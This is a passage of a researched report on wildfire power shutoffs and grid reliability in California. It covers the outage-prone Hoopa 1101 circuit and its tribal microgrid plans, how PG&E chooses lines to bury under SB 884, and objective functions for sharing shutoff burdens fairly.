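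The Hoopa circuit's roughly 2,200 customers average more than 100 hours without power a year, Peter Alstone, an engineer at Cal Poly Humboldt's Schatz Energy Research Center, told the North Coast Journal. In the same article, an official of the Redwood Coast Energy Authority, the public agency that buys electricity for the county, said the circuit's reliability was the seventh worst in the state. Both were speaking for a project that had just won federal money to fix the circuit, so they had a reason to emphasize its problems. But the National Wildlife Federation's *Defunding the Future* reports that Hoopa regularly appears among the worst circuits, for both the number and the length of outages, in the reliability reports of PG&E, which is a partner in the project.

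The Redwood Coast Energy Authority's *Local Tribes Committed to Saving Critical Energy Project* reports that tribal nations have 6.5 times as many outages, but this figure deserves less weight because it comes without a source or a clear comparison group.

Shutoffs to prevent fires account for only some of the 100 hours. Alstone mentioned shutoffs and winter storms, and an official of the Blue Lake Rancheria, a nearby tribe, added fallen limbs, extreme heat and earthquakes in Jefferson Public Radio's *New microgrid project will bring power resiliency to Northern California tribes*. Neither divided the hours by cause. A study limited to planned shutoffs would miss much of what these customers go through, even with a well-chosen comparison group.

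A system average would not show it either. 2,200 customers who each lose power for 100 hours a year account for about 13 million customer-minutes of outage. That adds only about two minutes a year to the average across PG&E's roughly 6 million accounts.

The circuit has roughly 130 medical baseline customers, an estimate that assumes their share is the same as in PG&E's high fire-risk area generally, about 5.9 percent. The true number could be lower if people far from a clinic are less likely to get the certificate, or higher if the population is older or sicker.

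The evidence of harm is mostly testimony. Linnea Jackson, who manages the Hoopa Valley tribe's utility district, described outages that last from hours to weeks and endanger elders and people on home dialysis. The outages also threaten two water treatment plants, twenty storage tanks and the broadband towers. Tribal members regularly drive generators to elders' homes to save their food, according to the California Energy Commission's *Backup Materials for Cal Poly Humboldt Sponsored Programs Foundation* (2026).

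Some of that food is hard to replace. Alstone said that many Native households in the region keep freezers because they can't always count on having enough to eat, and that they also store traditional foods that people can gather only at certain times of year. These accounts are consistent and make clear how outages do damage, but they don't measure how many people fall ill or how much food spoils.

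Parts of the weak line also can't accommodate rooftop solar panels and home batteries, according to Alstone. The Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Huffman Partners with Tribes, DOE to Bring Home $88 Million* (2024) notes that the circuit has no capacity for new development. A tribe that wants to build houses may therefore be unable to connect them.

### Three planned microgrids

A microgrid is a local grid with its own power supply that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. The Blue Lake Rancheria, near the coast, already had one during the 2019 shutoffs. It opened charging stations, set aside rooms for people who depended on medical devices, and sold fuel and ice to thousands of people.

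The Tribal Energy Resilience and Sovereignty project (TERAS) would extend the idea to Hoopa 1101. In the original plan, the Hoopa Valley, Yurok and Karuk tribes would each own a microgrid with solar panels and batteries, and PG&E would still own the wires. One microgrid would be at the Hoopa Valley substation and the others along a 26-mile stretch of the circuit, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *For 3 Outage-Prone Tribes, 3 Nested Microgrids Spanning 26 Miles*. The designers expected the microgrids to cut outage hours by 90 percent in the areas they served. Blue Lake Rancheria's *Nested Microgrid Plans* describes first testing the technology on the rancheria's own land, with state funding.

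Estimates of the savings from the microgrids differ. Cal Poly Humboldt put their cost at roughly half that of conventional work such as burying the line. Huffman's office gave $1 billion as the cost of burying and hardening the circuit, while the whole microgrid project was to cost $220 million, a little over a fifth of that. The microgrids are cheaper by either estimate, but burying the line would reduce the number of fires it starts, while the microgrids supply power when the line is off. Their own overhead wires may also have to be shut off if they run through dry trees in a high wind.

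### What became of the $88 million

The US Department of Energy announced an $87.6 million award in August 2024, which the tribes and their partners had to at least match. The Redwood Coast Energy Authority, which administers the grant, signed a conditional agreement in January 2025.

In October 2025 the department announced that it was terminating 321 awards nationwide. It did not notify the Authority, but TERAS was on a list of canceled projects that circulated at the time. Schaulis (2025), in *Trump admin, DOE to cut $87M in tribal energy project funding*, found the full amount on a list released by Democrats in Congress.

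The department later explained in court how the administration had chosen that month's cancellations. According to a summary of the filing in a federal affairs report in the Redwood Coast Energy Authority's *Board of Directors Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026), the department had listed 624 grants, and the White House budget office picked 284 of them "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". If TERAS was one of the 284, as seems likely, the condition of the circuit did not affect that choice.

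By February 2026 the department had offered to reopen negotiations over the award if the partners removed the community benefits and used no solar power, and the partners had agreed to talk, according to the minutes of the Redwood Coast Energy Authority (2026). On August 3 the department completed an environmental clearance under the same award number for a battery and an underground cable on the Hoopa Valley Reservation. The work listed in the National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Categorical Exclusion (CX) Determination Form* (2026) includes no solar panels. The clearance shows that the award was still active in August, but not that the government had paid any of it.

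State money may fill part of the gap. In June 2026, the California Energy Commission's staff proposed a $15.7 million grant for a microgrid in Hoopa, including the kind of solar array that the federal terms exclude. The tribe would own the microgrid, earn money from it in normal times and use it for backup power during outages. It is designed to supply power continuously for at least 24 hours, with diesel generators for longer outages. Most of California's shutoffs have lasted more than 24 hours, so the generators would probably run in many of them. The grant is less than a fifth of the federal award and would pay for equipment in Hoopa, so the communities farther up the line still need the rest of the plan.

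### Whether anything compels a repair

According to the National Wildlife Federation's article, no mechanism forces investment in circuits that repeatedly fail. That seems right for California's shutoff rules. PG&E must report each year on the circuits most at risk, but the report only requires an explanation, so the company can comply year after year with the same circuit on the list. The CPUC did penalize PG&E over the 2019 shutoffs, but for failures such as missed warnings, not for repeatedly cutting off the same places.

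A failing circuit can still get money through grid hardening or microgrid grants. Utilities choose which lines to harden mostly by fire risk, so frequent failures in winter storms don't give a line priority. Communities must compete for microgrid grants. The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Charts Course for Microgrid Incentive Program To Increase Community Resilience* describes a $200 million program for vulnerable and tribal communities with frequent outages, of which PG&E's share is $79.2 million. PG&E selected nine projects in 2025, four of them in tribal communities, according to Utility Dive. It added six more in September 2026, bringing the total to more than $73 million (Bonner, 2026, *PG&E selects six new California microgrids for US$30 million investment*) and leaving little of its share.

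PG&E chose the first nine microgrids by their ratio of benefit to cost, from 22 applications and about 50 inquiries, according to AltEnergyMag's *PG&E Advancing $43 Million for Nine New Community Microgrids in Northern California* (2025). Projects in low-income communities earned extra points. Lorenzo Kristov, a consultant on electricity policy, objected in Microgrid Knowledge that the process rewards communities that are good at writing applications, whatever their needs. The objection has some force, because the towns that most need microgrids may be isolated ones with no engineers on staff to help them apply.

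A utility might also repair a circuit simply because the benefit exceeds the cost, but whether it does depends on the price the utility puts on lost power. The table applies PG&E's two 2024 prices to Hoopa 1101, assuming that the $220 million project cuts outages by 90 percent on the whole circuit and costs nothing to run.

| | At the average price for all customers ($3.17 a minute) | At the household price ($0.06 a minute) |
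|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of outages | $42 million | $0.8 million |
| Yearly saving from the microgrids | $38 million | $0.7 million |
| Time to recover $220 million | About 6 years | More than 300 years |

Neither price fits a remote mountain circuit well. Such a circuit probably has few of the larger businesses that dominate the average, and the household price leaves out the water plant and the dialysis patient. But the two prices are so far apart that the choice between them nearly determines whether the project is judged worth building.

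### Tribal governments and their utilities

Federally recognized tribes are governments with their own authority over their land. For example, the Energy Commission's lawyers concluded that California's environmental review law did not apply to building the microgrid on the Hoopa Valley Reservation, and the tribe carried out its own review. Because tribes are governments, state agencies are expected to consult them as governments before making decisions, rather than treat them as members of the public who may submit comments.

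In December 2023, the CPUC ended a subsidy for running power lines to new buildings that also use gas or propane, to encourage all-electric construction. It acknowledged that it had not consulted any tribal government. Many tribal lands are far from existing lines and have frequent outages, so people there keep propane as a backup. The communities with the least reliable electricity had the most reason to use propane, so they were the most likely to lose the subsidy.

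Henshaw (2026) reported in *California pushes all-electric construction, but fails to consult tribes* that the Sycuan Band of the Kumeyaay Nation paid SDG&E $120,777 to connect a medical building. On December 3, 2026, the commissioners voted to restore the subsidy on tribal lands for future projects but not for completed ones, according to KQED's *California Skipped Tribal Consultation on a Climate Rule*. The proposal before them noted that utilities could have requested exceptions for tribes all along. It required the utilities to meet with the affected tribes, calculate what each had paid without the subsidy, and explain why they hadn't requested exceptions.

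Service on tribal land can also involve several utilities. In Hoopa, PG&E owns the circuit and the Redwood Coast Energy Authority buys power for the county. The tribe's utility district supplies federal power, but only to commercial sites, and this does not improve reliability. No single body is responsible for both the power and the wires, which is partly why the tribes want to own the microgrids.

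In *For Tribal governments, can energy sovereignty and economic self-sufficiency go hand-in-hand?*, Aiyana Washington describes two tribes that chose differently. The Navajo Nation runs its own utility, while the Moapa Band of Paiutes in Nevada leases land for a solar plant that supplies Los Angeles. Leasing brings in money but does not make the tribe's own power more reliable.

Area averages also tend to obscure how outages affect small tribal populations. Suppose a census area has 1,500 residents, including 300 tribal members at the far end of the line. If they lose power for 100 hours a year and everyone else for 10, the average is 28 hours, which describes neither group. The makeup of the Hoopa circuit is itself uncertain. Washington estimates that perhaps 20 percent of the people TERAS would serve are tribal members, which seems low for a line that runs through reservations.

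### Customers missing from the studies

Much of rural America gets its electricity from customer-owned cooperatives or public utility districts. These utilities generally set their own shutoff policies and answer to their own boards. The CPUC's shutoff records don't include outages at these utilities or at California's city-owned ones, so the studies of who loses power miss their customers.

The gap in public records is larger in other states, which lack a complete record of even their investor-owned utilities' shutoffs. A rural cooperative may have longer lines and less money for switches than PG&E, but it may also know its members well enough to phone the ones on oxygen. Without records of its outages, outsiders can't tell which of these differences matters more.

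## Who waits longest for safer lines

Because hardening involves a queue, a community with a dangerous line may wait a decade or more for a safer one. That delay is a harm of its own. Every year without hardening brings another season of fire risk from the old wire and, usually, more shutoffs to prevent the fire:

harm of delay = years of waiting × (yearly fire loss + yearly outage harm that hardening would remove)

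Many communities will still be waiting for safer lines when all current plans end. PG&E has about 25,000 miles of overhead distribution line in districts with a high fire threat. If regulators approve everything it proposes, the company expects to have buried or upgraded more than 11,000 miles by the end of 2037, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *PG&E proposes burying nearly 500 miles of Central Coast power lines* (2026). That would leave more than half of the line neither buried nor upgraded.

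### Ranking by total, by mile or by dollar

Burying every line would cost far too much, so utilities have to choose which ones to bury, and outsiders can't easily check their choices. *A Framework for Risk Assessment and Optimal Line Upgrade Selection* (2021) notes that the United States had no public database of how likely each line was to start a fire.

The simplest rule is to start with the line that has the highest total risk. *An Investment Prioritization Model for Wildfire Risk Mitigation Through Power Line Undergrounding* (2025) applies this rule to a test network, ranking lines by the damage that fires they start might do and spending the budget in that order. PG&E's planning model instead divides a segment's risk by its length, and the CPUC's rules rank projects by benefit per dollar.

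An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Two communities want their lines buried, at $3 million a mile.

| | Short project | Long project |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 miles | 25 miles |
| Cost | $30 million | $75 million |
| Fire loss avoided | $45 million | $60 million |
| Loss avoided per mile | $4.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Benefit per dollar | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The long project comes first when projects are ranked by total risk, but the short one comes first under the other two rules. Under those rules, the community on the long line waits longer even though it faces a third more risk. If the CPUC requires a ratio of at least 1, the long project may never be built.

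A good argument for ranking by dollars is that, for the $75 million the long project costs, the utility could complete two and a half projects like the short one and avoid $112.5 million of loss. More houses would burn under a rule that ignored this.

But the ratio has no term for time already spent waiting. Ten years from now the long project will still score 0.8, and every new project with a better score will have gone ahead of it. The same places will tend to be passed over each time, because a line with few houses per mile usually protects less property per dollar.

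Ranking by mile and ranking by dollar give the same order here only because both projects cost the same per mile. If the short line ran through rock and cost $6 million a mile, its ratio would fall to 0.75 and the long project would go first, even though neither community's risk had changed.

### Counting the shutoffs that burial would end

The table leaves out the outages. Suppose the long line serves 2,000 customers who have three 30-hour shutoffs a year, while the short line has none. Burial would prevent 120 shutoffs over 40 years. If later years count the same as early ones, the long project's ratio depends on the price assigned to an hour without power. PG&E's price is about $3.60 for households and about $190 on average across all customers.

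| Price per customer-hour | Value of avoided shutoffs | Long project's ratio | Which goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $0 | 0.8 | Short |
| $3.60 | $26 million | 1.1 | Short |
| $10 | $72 million | 1.8 | Long |
| $190 | $1.4 billion | 19 | Long |

The order changes when an hour without power is valued at about $7.30. At $10 an hour, each year of waiting costs the community on the long line $1.8 million in shutoffs, more than the $1.5 million in expected fire loss.

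Those savings disappear if the buried line gets its power from an older line that still needs shutoffs, so a planner who counts the savings has to look at the whole path the power takes.

### How feasibility and bundling change the list

A high risk ranking doesn't guarantee early construction. Burying a line often means digging on private land, and PG&E needs "lots and lots" of easements (rights to use that land), according to its *End to End Undergrounding Transcript*. A community's planned mileage can also change with access, weather and permits, and unfinished projects generally move to later years, according to PG&E's *Local Undergrounding Maps 2026-2027*. A high-risk canyon with steep rock and many landowners may wait years while crews work in easier places.

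The order of work also depends on how a utility divides a line into projects. Suppose the ten riskiest miles of the long line account for $48 million of its $60 million in avoidable loss. As a separate project, they score 1.6 and go ahead of the short line. The other 15 miles then score less than 0.3, so the utility may never bury them. People at the far end could keep losing power, because a partly hardened section can keep its old wind threshold. Treating all 25 miles as one project protects the far end but delays work on the riskiest ten.

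Utilities can shorten the wait by fitting overhead lines with insulated wire and stronger poles. This cuts the risk of an ignition by nearly 67 percent, compared with nearly 98 percent for burial, according to PG&E's *System Hardening and Undergrounding*. If crews could finish the overhead work in two years but couldn't bury the line for ten, the overhead work would prevent more fires in total over the first 27 years. Burial would prevent more over any longer period. By PG&E's figures, burial also cuts outages on the line by about 90 percent.

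Rebuilding after a fire creates another exception to the ranking. According to T&D World's *PG&E Completes 1,000 Miles of Underground Powerlines to Reduce Wildfire Risk*, 337 of the company's first 1,000 buried miles were in Butte County. The article also lists El Dorado, which dominated version 3 of PG&E's risk ranking, in a group of counties with more than 50 miles each. Part of the reason is probably the Butte County town of Paradise, where PG&E was already burying lines in 2019 after the Camp Fire. It makes sense to bury wires while a town is rebuilding its streets, but it keeps those crews from working in towns that haven't burned.

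### Who already has buried lines

Zhecheng Wang and colleagues mapped overhead power lines across California and found that lower-income communities have a disproportionate share of the fire-prone ones, according to Stanford University's *A solution for California's wildfire safety deficit* (2023).

The team trained an AI model to recognize overhead power lines in Google Street View images and used it to fill in the gaps where there were no images. They then overlaid the results on maps of tree cover and census data on income and education. This method makes up for the lack of public records, but a photograph taken from the road is better evidence of where a wire runs than of its condition.

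Wang and colleagues trace the gap to a California policy that, since the 1960s, has let towns, developers and property owners choose which lines to bury, with the utility paying a small part of the cost. They chose mainly based on whether the wires were ugly and whether the community could afford to remove them. Fire risk and income were not considered, so most of the burying took place in affluent areas.

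The team also estimated what it would cost to bury the remaining fire-prone lines if each neighborhood paid for its own. In the areas where fires are most likely to meet power lines, the cost was $37,000 per household at an income of $200,000. At an income of $50,000, it was more than three times that, or over two years' income. Much of the difference probably comes from how many households share each mile of line. At $3 million a mile, a cost of $37,000 per household implies about 81 households per mile, compared with 27 at $111,000.

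Each customer pays far less when the whole utility shares the cost. T&D World puts PG&E's recent work at $3.1 million a mile, which is about 50 cents per mile for each of the company's roughly 6 million accounts. Five thousand miles would cost about $2,600 per account, spread over decades, before financing costs and PG&E's profit.

Wang and colleagues propose subsidizing power line burial only in communities below an income threshold. Richer communities would pay for burial themselves or choose cheaper protection, such as steel poles and more tree trimming. PG&E already spreads the cost of its wildfire program across its customers, but without an income test. People in fire-prone areas seem to be better off on average than people in the valley cities, so a poor family in Fresno may help pay to bury the lines of a wealthy hillside suburb. That is easier to defend if the poorer hill towns aren't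 the last to have their lines buried.

### What burial adds to cheaper measures

The harm of waiting depends partly on what protects a line in the meantime. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) compares PG&E's main measures on the 767 circuits in its high fire-threat districts. It looks at fires started by trees and branches touching the wires, because such contact in those districts accounts for 98 percent of the area burned by fires from PG&E's distribution lines since 2015.

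The researchers trained a model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019 to estimate how likely each circuit would have been to start a fire on a given day without the new measures. This let them compare circuits and days with similar underlying risk.

PG&E had begun clearing all vegetation within 12 feet of some lines, where the law requires four feet, but it had failed to send crews to the riskiest circuits first. To study tree work, the researchers therefore compared dangerous circuits that got the extra clearing with equally dangerous ones that did not. For fast-trip settings, they compared high-risk days before and after PG&E turned the settings on.

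| Measure | Fewer ignitions from vegetation on high-risk days | Cost per building saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% (95% confidence interval 67 to 90) | Much lower than burial |
| Fast-trip settings plus shutoffs | Shutoffs assumed to prevent all while the power is off | Lower than burial |
| Burial | Assumed to prevent all | Lower than extra tree clearing |
| Extra tree clearing | 48% (3 to 73) | Highest |

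Without any of these efforts, vegetation would have started about 4.5 times as many fires in 2022 and 2023. Fast-trip settings account for about 80 percent of the reduction. This is better evidence than PG&E's own before-and-after figures because it adjusts for weather, tree work and hardening. It still compares later years with earlier ones, so another change at PG&E could explain part of the effect.

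For communities waiting for burial, the most important result is that burial achieves much less once fast-trip settings are on, because the settings have already removed most of the fire risk. Burial then costs roughly four times as much per building saved. Warner and colleagues estimate that the settings and shutoffs could match the risk reduction from PG&E's 10,000-mile burial goal with little or no burial, saving about $30 billion even after counting the extra outages.

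That saving is about $5,000 per PG&E account. Everyone would share it, but the outages that make it possible fall on people whose lines run through fire-prone areas. The researchers assigned a dollar value to those outages, with a separate value for customers who use electricity for medical devices, and they acknowledge that these values have shortcomings. They also left deaths and smoke out of their estimate of fire damage, which makes every measure look less worthwhile than it is.

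Fast-trip settings can also reverse the order of the two invented projects. If they remove 82 percent of the fire loss on both lines, burial would avoid only another $8.1 million in losses on the short line and $10.8 million on the long one. The short project's ratio drops to 0.27. The long project's ratio is still 1.1 when avoided shutoffs are priced at $10 an hour, and it stays ahead even at the household price. Once the cheap measures are in place, much of burial's remaining benefit to a community is keeping the power on, so a ranking based only on fire risk overlooks one of the best reasons to bury a line.

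### Whether PG&E buries its riskiest lines

The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, says PG&E often buries the wrong lines. Its expert witness in PG&E's current rate case summarized the evidence in Synapse Energy's *PG&E's Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk*. The witness divided the lines into ten bands using PG&E's own risk models and counted the buried miles in each.

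| | Chosen with version 2 of the model | Chosen with version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles buried | 584 | 192 |
| Share in the riskiest band | 13% | 35% |

The riskiest band under version 2 contained 681 miles, so PG&E could have buried all 584 miles there, but it buried just 75 in that band. The witness adds that 64 percent of the buried miles were in the bottom half by risk and 25 percent were in the lowest tenth.

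Those last two figures may sound worse than they are. The top band holds less than 3 percent of the 25,500 miles of line in PG&E's high-risk areas, so the bands don't seem to contain equal lengths of line. If each band holds a tenth of the total risk instead, the bottom five bands would cover far more than half of the miles, and a utility that picked lines at random would do most of its work there. But however the bands were drawn, PG&E left about 600 of its 681 riskiest miles out of this work.

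PG&E says it uses data and risk models to choose where burying lines brings the greatest benefit, and upgrades overhead lines where burial is not the best fit. Its first 1,000 buried miles reduced wildfire risk across its system by 8.4 percent, according to PG&E (2025). Those miles make up about 4 percent of the line in high-risk areas, so they were roughly twice as risky as the average mile there. The company forecast that 1,600 buried miles would contribute to an 18 percent reduction by the end of 2026. If burial accounts for all of that reduction, each of the later 600 miles reduces risk by almost twice as much as each of the first 1,000.

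Both sides may therefore be right. PG&E has chosen better than chance, and is improving, but it has done much less than its models would have allowed. Easements, rock and the rebuilding of Paradise could explain some of the gap. Finding out how much would require knowing, for each of the riskiest miles, whether PG&E had found burial impossible, protected the line some other way or not got to it.

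Profit may also influence the choice, because a utility earns a regulated return on what it builds. Burying lines therefore adds to its profits in a way that changing a setting does not. Warner and colleagues warn that this leads utilities to favor expensive construction. The incentive gives PG&E a reason to bury many miles, but it doesn't explain a preference for low-risk miles unless those are also quicker to build.

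### The ten-year plan

California's Senate Bill 884, passed in 2022, lets the large utilities propose ten-year plans for burying power lines instead of asking for money every four years. PG&E announced a goal of burying 10,000 miles of line in July 2021, but did not file its plan until around the start of October 2026. The plan covers about 5,000 miles between 2028 and 2037, in more than 30 counties. With the 1,900 miles that PG&E expects to finish by the end of 2027, the total would be about 6,900 miles, which leaves communities that were counting on the other 3,100 without a date for burial.

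PG&E and its regulator, the CPUC, blame each other for the wait. *Response of Pacific Gas and Electric Company to President Reynolds's Questions* (2026) says that state agencies told PG&E not to file until they had adopted rules, and then kept changing the rules. The CPUC's president replied in the commission's *SB 884 Undergrounding Program and Electric Undergrounding Plan (EUP) Filing* (2026) that PG&E had nearly five years to prepare, and that a funding gap could halt projects and drive away experienced contractors.

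Each plan goes through two reviews. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) first has nine months to decide whether the plan would substantially improve reliability and reduce wildfire risk. For PG&E's plan, which was the subject of a public workshop on October 15, that period ends around the middle of 2027. If Energy Safety approves the plan, the CPUC reviews its costs. PG&E expects a final decision in the first half of 2028.

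Projects must also pass a series of screens before they enter a plan. Energy Safety's *Revised Draft 10-Year Electrical Undergrounding Plan Guidelines* (2025) puts an analysis of each project's risk third and prioritization last. PG&E has warned that changes to the benefit-cost formula could alter which measure it recommends at the third screen, so the choice of formula could determine whether a town gets buried lines.

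That argument has gone on for more than a year. An August 2025 draft of the CPUC's rules would have banned the bent scaling curve that gives extra weight to catastrophes, and left ordinary reliability out of the calculation, by PG&E's account. The company said it probably couldn't file a plan under those rules. In December the Commission removed the proposed ratio (Baustin, 2025, *California utilities score regulatory victory in wildfire resilience fight*) and left the formula to a later proceeding. The Commission's own Public Advocates Office, TURN and a third group asked for a rehearing, which the Commission refused in its *Order Modifying Resolution SPD-37 and Denying Rehearing of the Resolution, as Modified* (CPUC, 2026). In August 2026 the Public Advocates Office (2026) urged the Commission to reject the utilities' proposed formula.

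The Commission now has a proposed decision on how to carry out the law. PG&E says the decision could significantly reduce the amount of line the company buries, according to CBS News' *Proposed SB 884 implementation would reduce undergrounding of powerlines, PG&E says*.

PG&E puts the plan's long-term benefits at $117 billion. Its chief executive told analysts that the work would cost about $1 billion a year, according to T&D World's *PG&E Prepping Filing Outlining 5,000 Undergrounding Miles by 2037*. At that rate, the benefits would be more than ten times the cost. At today's $3.1 million a mile, 5,000 miles would cost about $15.5 billion, and the ratio would be between 7 and 8. Both ratios depend heavily on the price assigned to lost power, the shape of the scaling curve and how much risk PG&E assumes that fast-trip settings have already removed.

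Another dispute could matter more to communities with low scores. In its *Opening Comments for Draft Resolution SPD-37* (2025), PG&E asked the Commission to set cost-recovery conditions for the whole portfolio rather than for each project. The two invented projects together cost $105 million and avoid $105 million of fire loss, so they just reach a ratio of 1 as a portfolio, but the long project fails when judged separately. Portfolio rules can therefore allow work in a thinly settled community, but they can also allow the low-risk miles that TURN objects to.

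SB 884's main tests don't distinguish between those uses. Energy Safety looks at reliability and wildfire risk. The law also requires a utility to show the CPUC any substantial improvement in safety and reduction in cost compared with other measures, according to its text on the legal database Counsel Stack. These tests measure the plan's total effect, not how poor the communities at the back of the queue are or how long they have been there. The reliability test could help rural places with frequent outages, but a plan could also pass it by improving service for people who already have few outages.

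PG&E's finances could also lengthen the wait for safer lines. In September 2026 the company said it would defer about $2 billion of investment planned for 2027, after complaining that a proposed state law did too little to protect it from wildfire costs, according to Insurance Journal's *PG&E Files 10-Year Plan to Underground 5,000 Miles of Power Lines* (2026).

### When fire comes somewhere else

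All of these rankings depend on planners knowing roughly where the worst fires will be. The Eaton fire, which started in the hills above Altadena in Los Angeles County on January 7, 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Many of those buildings stood outside the zones the state had mapped as very high fire hazard.

In September 2025 the US Justice Department sued Southern California Edison, alleging that its equipment started the Eaton fire. Edison's own inquiry that year included an unused high-voltage transmission line in Eaton Canyon as a possible source. If that line started the fire, even an accurate risk ranking of local distribution lines would not have prevented it. SB 884 also covers only distribution lines.

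Some fire-prevention measures depend more than others on an accurate risk map. Suppose a utility buries 20 of its 100 miles of line because a model puts 60 percent of the fire risk there. If the true share is 30 percent, burial prevents half as many fires as planned, and the utility can't move the buried wires. Fast-trip settings on all 100 miles would prevent about 82 percent of vegetation fires on high-risk days whichever share is correct. Warner and colleagues similarly argue that if fire risk shifts unexpectedly, buried lines may not deliver the benefits that justified their cost, while utilities can adjust settings and tree work as the risk changes.

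This is a reason to protect every line cheaply before protecting a few completely. There is still reason to bury lines, because fast-trip settings fail to prevent nearly a fifth of ignitions and leave people with outages.

Communities that a map wrongly ranks as low risk wait longer for hardening, and residents who believe the ranking have less reason to prepare. SB 884's undergrounding program partly corrects for this. According to CPUC's *Resolution SPD-37*, utilities can use the program in the two highest fire-threat tiers and in areas rebuilding after a wildfire. A neighborhood outside those tiers can therefore qualify for buried lines only after it has burned.

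## Ways to write fairness into the decision

Most computer models for planning shutoffs minimize total harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026), for example, mentions the unequal effects on low-income and medically vulnerable people but frames the problem as a balance between fire risk and the cost of outages. In such a model, it makes no difference who loses power. A planner who wants it to matter can change the objective, which is the quantity the model minimizes, or add a limit that every plan must meet.

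### Three areas in one storm

Suppose a utility supplies three areas that use 100, 60 and 40 megawatts, and two plans would keep the fire risk from a coming storm under the same limit. The concentrated plan cuts off the smallest area entirely, a loss of 40 megawatts. The shared plan cuts a quarter of the power in every area, a loss of 25 + 15 + 10 = 50 megawatts.

The table scores both plans under five rules, and the lower score wins. Area *i* uses dᵢ megawatts and loses sᵢ of them. hᵢ is the share of its power that it lost in earlier storms, and wᵢ is a weight for its residents' needs. We assume that the smallest area lost all its power in the last storm and has a weight of 1.5, while the others lost none and have a weight of 1.

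| Rule | Score | Concentrated plan | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | Sum of sᵢ | 40 | 50 |
| Smallest worst share | Largest sᵢ ÷ dᵢ | 100% | 25% |
| Smallest gap | Largest sᵢ ÷ dᵢ minus smallest sᵢ ÷ dᵢ | 100 points | 0 points |
| Penalty for repeats | Sum of (1 + hᵢ) × sᵢ | 80 | 60 |
| Weight by need | Sum of wᵢ × sᵢ | 60 | 55 |

Only the smallest-total rule favors the concentrated plan. Choosing the shared plan instead costs 10 megawatts, which can sound like a lot or a little. It is 25 percent more load shed. But *Fairness for distribution network hosting capacity* (2025), which deals with how much local generation a network can accept, defines the price of fairness as a fraction of the best achievable total:

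price of fairness = (best total − fair total) ÷ best total

Applied to the power that customers still receive, that is (160 − 150) ÷ 160, or about 6 percent.

### What each rule values

Minimizing the total power lost is the utilitarian choice, since it counts each lost megawatt the same wherever it occurs. The argument for it is that any other rule may leave more people without power. But it doesn't account for who loses power or how often. An area where a shutoff adds little to the total in one storm will probably add little in the next, so the same people may lose power repeatedly.

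Minimizing the worst share gives priority to whoever is worst off, an idea usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The rule does not depend on how many people are affected. If the smallest area were a single cabin, the rule would still cut a quarter of the power to the other two areas to spare it. It also no longer helps choose between plans when the worst loss is unavoidable. If the smallest area goes dark under every plan, the worst share is always 100 percent, even if the other two areas lose all their power too. The usual fix is leximin, which minimizes the worst loss, then the second worst, and so on. *Fairly Wired* (2025) takes this approach to dividing scarce electricity.

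Minimizing the gap treats equality as valuable in itself, but a planner can close a gap by making the better-off worse off. Philosophers call this problem the leveling-down objection. If the smallest area has to lose power anyway, the only way to eliminate the gap is to black out all three areas, shedding 200 megawatts instead of 40. A planner can set a maximum gap instead, but in that storm, meeting a strict limit would require the same unnecessary shutoffs.

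A penalty for repeated outages is a way of having communities take turns losing power. It suits California, where evidence shows that some communities lose power several times while others nearby never do. But it can move outages to towns that are less prepared for them.

Weighting by need assumes that the same outage is worse for people who are less able to cope with it. Somebody has to choose the weight, and in this example any weight above 1.33 for the smallest area reverses the decision. The rule doesn't necessarily protect small areas. If the people with the greatest needs live in the largest area, it favors the concentrated plan even more strongly than the smallest-total rule does.

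### Where to put the weight

A weight for vulnerability can also bring vulnerable people more outages. Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, put the weight on fire damage. For each transmission line, their model multiplies three things:

line risk = P(ignition) × social vulnerability of the tracts the line crosses × acres burned

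The operator can keep lines on only while their combined risk stays under a limit. Suppose two lines each have a 1 percent chance of starting a 1,000-acre fire, and the tracts they cross score 0.8 and 0.4 for vulnerability. Their risks are then 8 and 4, so switching off the line through the more vulnerable tracts does twice as much to meet the limit. People there get more protection from fire and possibly more outages. (Only possibly, because a transmission line may supply somewhere else.)

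The obvious correction is to weight outages as well, but if the same people face both the fire and the outage, the weights cancel. A shutoff is worthwhile if

w × fire loss > w × outage loss

and that holds exactly when the fire loss is greater than the outage loss, whatever the weight. A single vulnerability weight therefore affects a local shutoff decision only when the fire and the outage would hit different people. Otherwise the planner needs separate weights for the two harms. A person on a ventilator, for example, may be in much more danger than average from an outage and also somewhat more from a fire.

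### A high fairness score can hide a blackout

Researchers often grade a plan with a single index. A common one is Jain's index, which *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) gives as

J = (sum of uᵢ)² ÷ (N × sum of uᵢ²)

where uᵢ is what each of N customers or areas receives, and 1 is perfectly equal. If 99 areas have full power and one has none, J = 99² ÷ (100 × 99) = 0.99. That looks excellent, although one community is completely dark. The ratio of the smallest uᵢ to the largest, another measure on the same list, would be zero.

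*Stateful Pricing and Allocation for Repeated Constrained DER Coordination in Distribution Networks* (2026) warns that Jain's fairness index can hide persistently poor service on individual feeders (circuits), so it reports the worst-served feeder separately. Any utility that publishes a fairness index should also report its worst-served feeder.

### A trial with ten days of fire weather

Utilities usually switch off every line that exceeds a threshold. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, instead choose lines for the whole network at once, because many combinations remove about the same fire risk but leave different places without power. Their method is a rolling optimization, meaning that the model makes a new plan each day in light of what has already happened:

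1. It finds the best plan without considering fairness, by minimizing α × (load shed ÷ total demand) + (1 − α) × (remaining fire risk ÷ total fire risk). The weight α falls from 0.6 on the safest days to 0.3 on the most dangerous.
2. It solves the problem again, minimizing β × (load shed ÷ total demand) + (1 − β) × unfairness. The fire risk may be at most 5 percent higher than in step 1.
3. It switches off the chosen lines, simulates the day and adds each place's actual losses to a running tally. Older losses count 10 percent less with each day that passes.
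4. It moves on to the next day.

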